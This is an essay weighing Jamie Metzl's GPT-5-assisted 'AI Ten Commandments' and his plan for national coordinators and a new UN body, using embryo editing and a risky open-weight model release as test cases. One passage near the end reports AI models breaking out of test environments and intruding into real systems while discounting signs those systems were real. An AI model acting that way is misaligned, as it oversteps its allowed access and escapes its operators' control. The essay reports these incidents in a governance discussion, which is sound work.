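Metzl published *The AI Ten Commandments*, his book with GPT-5, on 21 April 2026. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that he first asked the model for the ten principles that would bring the most peace, happiness and flourishing if everyone followed them. He asked it to base them on all of recorded history and every religious and moral tradition. He then spent thousands of exchanges asking what the principles meant and where they came from.

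Metzl wrote the outline and the main argument himself. For passages that summarised a large field, such as how ant colonies work, he gave GPT-5 a thesis and some points to make, asked for changes, and edited the result. He told The Creative Penn that the first draft took two days. He then cut 40 percent of it, rewrote the rest and hired two human editors.

Keen On's *The Eleventh Commandment*, the summary of a podcast interview, lists the ten principles. In brief, they are:

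1. Show every being compassion and respect its dignity.
2. Do no harm, and protect the vulnerable.
3. Be truthful, honest and humble.
4. Share, above all with people in need.
5. Try to understand people before you judge them.
6. Settle conflicts fairly, with forgiveness and a wish to heal.
7. Live in harmony with nature.
8. Prefer wisdom to dominance.
9. Respect other people's freedom and uniqueness.
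10. Treat life as sacred, and live with gratitude and love.

Despite the title, these are rules for people. In Infosys' *The AI 10 Commandments* (2026), Metzl describes them as principles for how humans treat each other and the world around them. One of the book's endorsers nonetheless compares it to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, has suggested rules for AI systems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), including "Do not evade human oversight." Reif wants rules so clear that anyone can tell when an AI has broken one, a standard that few of Metzl's principles would meet even when applied to people.

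Metzl says the principles are what humanity's traditions have in common, but he asked GPT-5 which principles would make people peaceful and happy. Many traditions share less gentle ideas, such as loyalty to one's own group or harsh punishment for wrongdoers, which a question about peace would tend to filter out. He also told Infosys that a tradition is "beyond the pale" if it needs others to be absolutely wrong, especially if it uses this to justify harming them. That may be a good rule, but it is his own, and it excludes some of what people have actually believed. A language model answers from patterns in the text it was trained on, so asking it for a comprehensive analysis of human history doesn't mean it will perform one.

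### Trying the principles on embryo editing

Couples who risk passing on a serious inherited disease can use embryo selection, but Croydon notes that it often leaves them with too few healthy embryos to implant. She wants heritable editing to remain an option for them. She also describes a meeting of Japanese bioethicists in December 2018 at which one speaker after another called for a complete ban. One argued that descendants can't consent to the change.

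The second principle, on harm, doesn't settle this. Supporters of editing can say that a child who would inherit the disease is vulnerable and needs protection. Opponents can reply that current editing tools make unintended changes to DNA, which the child might suffer from and pass on. The ninth principle has the same problem, because the parents' freedom to have a healthy child conflicts with the freedom of descendants who had no say. To decide the case, people would need to know how much risk is acceptable and whose freedom comes first. He Jiankui's experiment does violate the principles, but nearly everyone had already condemned it.

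Metzl told The Creative Penn that nobody wants autonomous killer drones, but that if he were Ukraine's defence minister he would ask what it would take to build them. The principle "do no harm" seems to forbid the drones, while "protect the vulnerable" might require them, and Metzl based his choice on Ukraine's situation.

### Keen's objection and Kant's league of peace

Andrew Keen, who hosts Keen On, told Metzl that the principles are so unobjectionable that they amount to nothing. He thought people could get most of them from a local Buddhist centre, without GPT-5. Metzl partly agreed, but argued that having no stated universal norms is dangerous because people who haven't said what they want will find it harder to get. He gave the example of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who described a league of peace in 1795. The UN Charter followed 150 years later, after two world wars.

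Metzl is right that ideas can come long before institutions, but Kant's essay was much more specific than the ten principles. Kant wanted states to abolish standing armies over time, adopt republican constitutions and join a federation, and a government could accept or reject each of these. The treaty Metzl proposed in 2008 is closer to Kant's proposal than the principles are. One success is also weak evidence of how often such ideas succeed, and Metzl thinks the UN has now largely failed.

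The world already has a statement of universal norms, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Governments accepted it, at least on paper, after their representatives had argued over the wording. This counts against the claim in The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* that attempts to make a universal ethics legitimate have failed in the past and will fail for AI.

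### Can a model's summary replace public debate?

Metzl thinks AI can see humanity as a whole, much as a person looking down at an ant colony can see what no single ant can. In a June 2024 column, *Can AI Foster a Global Consciousness?*, he imagined an algorithm that would study every religious and secular tradition and write a manifesto. He thought people might give the manifesto "the same legitimacy as the Talmud", the central text of Jewish law and commentary.

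This comparison weakens his case. The Talmud records the disagreements of many rabbis, often without settling them, and Jewish communities gave it authority by studying and arguing about it for centuries, whereas the ten principles came from one man's exchanges with one model. Robert Wright raises a related doubt in a book that Kirkus Reviews (2026) covered. He asks why anyone should expect a language model to be more enlightened than humans if it is a distillation of human thought.

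Dryzek and colleagues observe that most people don't yet have settled views on genome editing, so part of the assembly's work is to help them form some. A model can't find those views by summarising old scriptures. *Malleable Morality* quotes the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme, who argues that only inclusive deliberation can make decisions about humanity's future democratically legitimate, and that people must be able to challenge a consensus at any time. The people whose traditions GPT-5 summarised had no chance to object to the summary.

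Metzl usually asks for less than his 2024 column implies. He told Infosys that managers should share the principles with their teams and start conversations about values. Rabbi Angela Buchdahl similarly endorsed the book as a modern commentary, not as a replacement for the original Ten Commandments. A citizens' assembly could read the list on its first morning to start discussion, though members would still have to decide for themselves what to do about embryos. AI could also help with translation, since Dryzek and colleagues consider discussion in many languages a formidable challenge.

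## National regulators, national coordinators and a new United Nations body

In 2024, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, Metzl posted an extract from *Superconvergence* that set out his plan for putting agreed principles into practice. In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, he treats pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI as versions of one collective action problem, because the dangers are global but separate countries hold the power to deal with them. He compares tackling these dangers one at a time to making a new vaccine for every strain of flu, and would rather look for a common solution, like a universal vaccine.

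A universal flu vaccine would target something all the strains have in common, but the dangers Metzl describes share a cause only loosely, and their remedies differ a lot. Slowing climate change means changing how billions of people use energy, while controlling nuclear weapons means monitoring a limited number of governments and sites. One company's decision to release one AI model might be enough to cause harm everywhere. A single body could share information about all these dangers, but it would need separate tools for each.

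### No worldwide rulebook

Metzl thinks each country should regulate according to its own values and needs, rather than follow one global set of rules. But he complains that some countries have strict rules on genome editing or high-risk virus research while others have weak rules or none. At a minimum, he wants there to be no "regulatory and governance black holes" anywhere.

Countries that regulate well would help the others through training programmes and institutes that collect best practice. Metzl also wants each field to borrow what works in another. His examples include:

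- bodies like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments;
- registries, so that researchers can't do risky work in secret;
- observatories that keep track of what is happening around the world;
- tool kits that help organisations meet basic standards.

This approach is more realistic than a world regulator, but it mainly helps with countries that have no rules. The harder disputes are between countries whose rules conflict. A state that licenses embryo enhancement after careful review is regulating according to its own values, as Metzl says it should, but its neighbours may still object.

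### Can one country keep enhancement out?

In *Hacking Darwin*, Metzl considers such a neighbour and argues that a country could keep edited people out only by testing everyone at the border. He says it would also have to decide what to do with enhanced people already inside. If it exiled them, it would still have to imprison or exile their children, or forbid those children to have children of their own. He expects edits to spread into the population anyway, just as modified crops spread into nearby fields and gene-drive mosquitoes cross borders.

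The mosquito comparison is misleading. A gene drive is a genetic change designed so that nearly all offspring inherit it, which lets it spread quickly through a population. A parent with one copy of an ordinary edit passes it to only about half of their children. If a thousand edited people moved to a country of ten million, some of their descendants would carry the edit, but its share of the gene pool would stay roughly constant unless it helped people have more children. So a few edited immigrants would give most countries no reason to test anyone.

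Reviewers of the book disagreed about this argument. The Center for Genetics and Society cited it as an example of Metzl's "superficially plausible extrapolation" and objected to his remark that the country's leader would start to adopt the language of Nazism. The UK Human Rights Blog accepted in *Enforceable ethics in the age of gene enhancement* (2019) that a ban would be unenforceable, but found Metzl's regulatory ideas no better than what UNESCO and the Council of Europe had produced twenty years earlier.

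Metzl had doubts about a treaty too. In the book, he asked how a treaty against a technology that many people want could succeed when countries had failed to agree on an enforceable one for climate change. This may be why his 2024 plan relies on coordination rather than a treaty.

### Coordinators, a UN body and a summit

Most countries have appointed someone to coordinate their climate policy and deal with counterparts abroad. Metzl sees a good case for similar officials for AI, synthetic biology and nuclear proliferation, but fears that so many coordinators would get in each other's way. He therefore wants each country to appoint one coordinator for all "common global challenges and opportunities", in addition to its specialist regulators.

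Metzl doesn't say how senior the national coordinator would be. A coordinator who could overrule the ministers for health, energy and defence would be close to a second head of government, and few leaders would appoint one. Without that power, the coordinator would mostly bring people together. That would help if the health ministry lacked information the AI regulator had, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement between them.

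A new body under the United Nations would coordinate the coordinators. Metzl gives it a long list of other jobs:

- grade the world and every country each year on governance and preparedness;
- help countries plan how to fix their weaknesses;
- run regular exercises that test how the world would respond to a major crisis;
- coordinate the response when a real crisis comes;
- give civil society, religious and indigenous groups a way to contribute;
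- help share benefits such as vaccines as widely as is safe.

States would back the body, but it would have "a high degree of depoliticized autonomy". Metzl doesn't say who would choose its head, how members would vote, or whether a country could refuse to let the graders in. The body's autonomy depends on these details, because a government that pays for it and appoints its director can pressure it over a bad grade.

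Grades can also be wrong. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for epidemic preparedness, and the country then recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other. An exercise might have exposed some of the weaknesses the index missed, so the exercises may be the more valuable part of Metzl's proposal.

Metzl would start the process with a Global Interdependence Summit of all heads of government, the UN agencies, and civil society, youth, religious and indigenous groups. They would agree on principles for an interdependent world, building on the UN Charter and existing human rights agreements. Even if they agreed, the new body's powers and budget could remain undecided, and governments are more likely to fight over those than over the principles.

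### OneShared.World

Metzl had already tried to create public demand for such reforms. In a March 2020 blog post, *Declaration of Global Interdependence*, he called on governments to meet in the spirit of the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the UN. He argued that states and international organisations could not solve global problems by themselves, and that a worldwide democratic movement should push them.

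About 130 people from 23 countries joined the first video meeting on 1 April, and the movement, OneShared.World, launched on 6 May. Volunteers revised Metzl's draft, and the group published the result as the Declaration of Interdependence on 12 May. In it, the group asked world leaders, the UN, the G7 and the G20 to put interdependence at the centre of their agendas. The movement had 5,000 members early on, according to Hadassah Magazine's *Wider World*.

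That was fast, but 5,000 people can't put much pressure on a government. Metzl admitted in the original post that he didn't know how to include people who live under authoritarian rule or have no internet access, how to keep security services from manipulating the movement, or how to grow from a small group to billions. Including people under authoritarian rule is an especially serious problem for AI and biotechnology, because China is a leading power in both and its citizens can't freely campaign for a global movement.

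### A test case: one country approves a risky AI model

Suppose a company wants to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. The company's national regulator examines the model and approves the release, but experts in other countries think the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

The other governments first have to find out, which they might do through a registry if the company's country belongs to one that covers AI models. Their coordinators can then contact that country's coordinator. Metzl's plan helps most here, since today a worried government may not know whom to call. But he doesn't give the coordinator the power to reverse the regulator's decision, and a government that considers the risk acceptable has little reason to reverse it.

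The UN body can analyse the risk and publish its findings, but the plan gives it no power to delay the release. It would need the company's permission to test the model, because Metzl gives it no right of access. It can also lower the country's grade, but it grades only once a year, so the change could come long after the release.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. Other countries can ban the model, but Metzl's border argument is much stronger here than it is for embryos, because a file crosses borders far more easily than a pregnant woman does. An epidemic that starts abroad can also still reach a country that banned the model.

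Other governments could impose sanctions, which they can already do without Metzl's body. The UN Security Council could make sanctions binding on all countries, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China, the countries most likely to produce such a model, are both permanent members and could veto sanctions against themselves.

If someone used the model to start an outbreak, the UN body would coordinate the response. Its teams would need permission to enter the affected country, which can be delayed. Metzl wrote in 2020 that the Chinese authorities waited at least four days to tell the WHO about the new coronavirus, and that another 42 days passed before they let in the first WHO medical team.

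### Nuclear precedents and "runaway AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and others called for AI regulators like those that oversee nuclear energy and weapons. Metzl calls these proposals "admirable and essential" but warns that the nuclear efforts, though far better than nothing, "have also significantly failed". In 2008 he had a higher opinion of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the model for his own proposed treaty.

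He doesn't explain why he changed his mind. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. That is a failure if the goal was to abolish them, but it is far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. His later verdict also raises a problem for his own plan, because the NPT has binding obligations and inspectors, and the body he proposes has neither. He could answer that rivalry between states undermines any single-subject treaty, so states have to fix the larger system first. But he doesn't show how coordinators and yearly grades would reduce that rivalry.

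It is also unclear how dangerous Metzl thinks AI could become. In the 2024 essay he lists "runaway AI" among the threats the world must solve. In June 2026 he told Infosys that "AGI is BS", referring to artificial general intelligence. He said AGI already exists if the term means AI that can do many things. If it means AI that can fully replace human intelligence, he doubts it will ever exist, because human intelligence is embodied and took nearly four billion years to evolve.

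Metzl can be right that machines will never replace human intelligence and still have good reason to worry about AI, because an AI system can escape its operators' control without being able to do everything a person does. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models broke out of test environments. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems were real. But Metzl doesn't define "runaway AI", so a regulator couldn't use the phrase to decide which systems to restrict.

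He is no more specific about what AI developers should have to do. In the essay he asks for new national laws, new institutions and "essential guardrails". In the Infosys interview he says good governance means "moving at the right pace with the right safeguards". He does not call in either one for compulsory tests before release, licences for developers or a limit on how powerful a model may be.

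The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, goes much further. Its protocol would forbid anyone to develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. The convention also proposes a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor whether members follow them, a joint research laboratory and a way to settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt it first. In the test case, members would at least have a rule to cite against the release and an agency to complain to, though a country that never joined could ignore both.

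### Is the plan practical?

Kirkus Reviews, in a favourable review of *Superconvergence*, noted that Metzl knows his UN agency would be difficult to create, especially since China has made dominance in these technologies a national goal. Other writers, who are not discussing Metzl, have made more detailed objections to global agreements on AI, and much of what they say applies to his plan.

James Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that countries reach agreements when they see the same threat, agree that they must deal with it, and keep the number of negotiators small. He thinks China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development. He considers the UN the wrong place to start because its membership is so broad, and he warns that participants from outside government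 can turn negotiations into seminars. By these standards, Metzl's summit, to which every government and many other groups would be invited, would be a very poor place to negotiate. But Metzl wants the summit only to agree on principles, and it might still be a reasonable place to do that.

Metzl admits it is ironic to ask for cooperation just as great-power rivalry is pulling countries apart, "but that is the point". He says Roosevelt and Churchill planned the United Nations in 1941, when their countries were losing the war. The example supports planning early, but Roosevelt and Churchill had a common enemy, and their countries came out of the war with enough power to carry out the plan. Metzl's two examples of successful reform, in 1648 and 1945, both followed terrible wars, and he has no example of countries rebuilding the international system to prevent a disaster.

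Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives a better answer to the rivalry objection. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he points out that rival states have cooperated on the ozone layer and infectious disease, and recently agreed on UN treaties on cybercrime and the oceans. He supports a light compact on extreme AI risks, with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. According to ICT4Peace, the report behind this idea found that countries including the United States and China were increasingly taking complementary approaches to the most severe risks. This is encouraging for a limited agreement on AI, but much weaker support for a body that covers every global danger at once.

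Funding the reforms is another problem. Metzl says they would need a "monumental" amount of money but would cost little compared with pandemics and wars. That may be true for the world as a whole, but each government would still prefer the others to pay, which is the same collective action problem the body is supposed to solve. In Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Jamie Metzl on Global Interdependence* (2020), the interviewer asked who would pay for a more responsible economy, and Metzl replied that companies need common standards and regulation so that no firm loses out by doing the right thing. No authority can impose such rules on governments the way a national government can impose them on its companies.

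Metzl called the WHO "underfunded, understaffed, and under-empowered by states" in 2020 and repeated the criticism in 2024. Its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States, long its largest funder, had given notice in January that it would leave, and its membership ended in January 2026. Metzl uses the WHO's weakness to argue for a better system, but it is also a good reason to expect that governments would give a new body too little money, staff and power.

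### What the UN already does on AI

A new body would also overlap with existing ones. The General Assembly has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is close to the kind of shared research body Metzl wants. It has also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes as a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society in Geneva in July.

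The panel had a preliminary report ready by then. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and resources) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, listed his priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

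These institutions can inform and persuade, but they can't make a country stop a release. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes a speaker in Geneva who called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible". Guterres is also leaving after ten years, at a time that *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls critical for global AI governance.

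Metzl could reply that the panel and the Dialogue cover only AI, and that people who work on different dangers keep reinventing the same ideas. That is a fair reason to share methods between fields. But he also wants specialist institutions for AI and synthetic biology, so his proposed UN body would add another layer above them.

### Narrower alternatives

Metzl's plan could also distract governments from problems they can already address. He says work on each danger should continue, but he also writes that if the world solves pandemics and not climate change, "we lose", and that small victories "won't amount to much" without larger reform. This is an exaggeration, because preventing a pandemic could save millions of lives even if climate change isn't solved.

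Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, agree that AI and biotechnology are converging and that global institutions are falling behind, but they propose repairs to specific parts of the system. They would give more staff and money to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and strengthen its weak provisions for checking compliance. They also want better standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and national and international safeguards against AI that helps people make bioweapons.

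Lewis is less worried about such weapons, because they are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use. He writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, but this overlooks the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Patrick and Barton describe those letters and add that fear of retaliation, which restrains states, may not restrain a terrorist group.

Strengthening the convention has at least some political support. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel advises the convention's members to use this political opening and worry less about the details. That seems sensible, though a working verification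 system would require much more than a promise in a speech.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also wants international institutions, specifically for AI. She has repeated a call for an international AI safety body, first made in 2023 by The Elders, a group of former world leaders. She also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* describes as a plea for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI risks are unacceptable.

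Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Metzl thinks the efforts in those two areas have mostly failed. Even so, a partial success like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a big improvement on what exists for AI. World leaders called for restraint at the UN in September 2026. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this but added in *Statement* (2026) that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

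DNA screening is one of the more practical measures in the test case. Someone who used the AI model to design a virus would probably still have to order DNA from a company, which could check the order and refuse it. AI might help the buyer disguise a dangerous sequence, and some companies might not check, so screening wouldn't stop everyone. But screening could still work after the model is released, and a government can require its own companies to do it without waiting for a summit.
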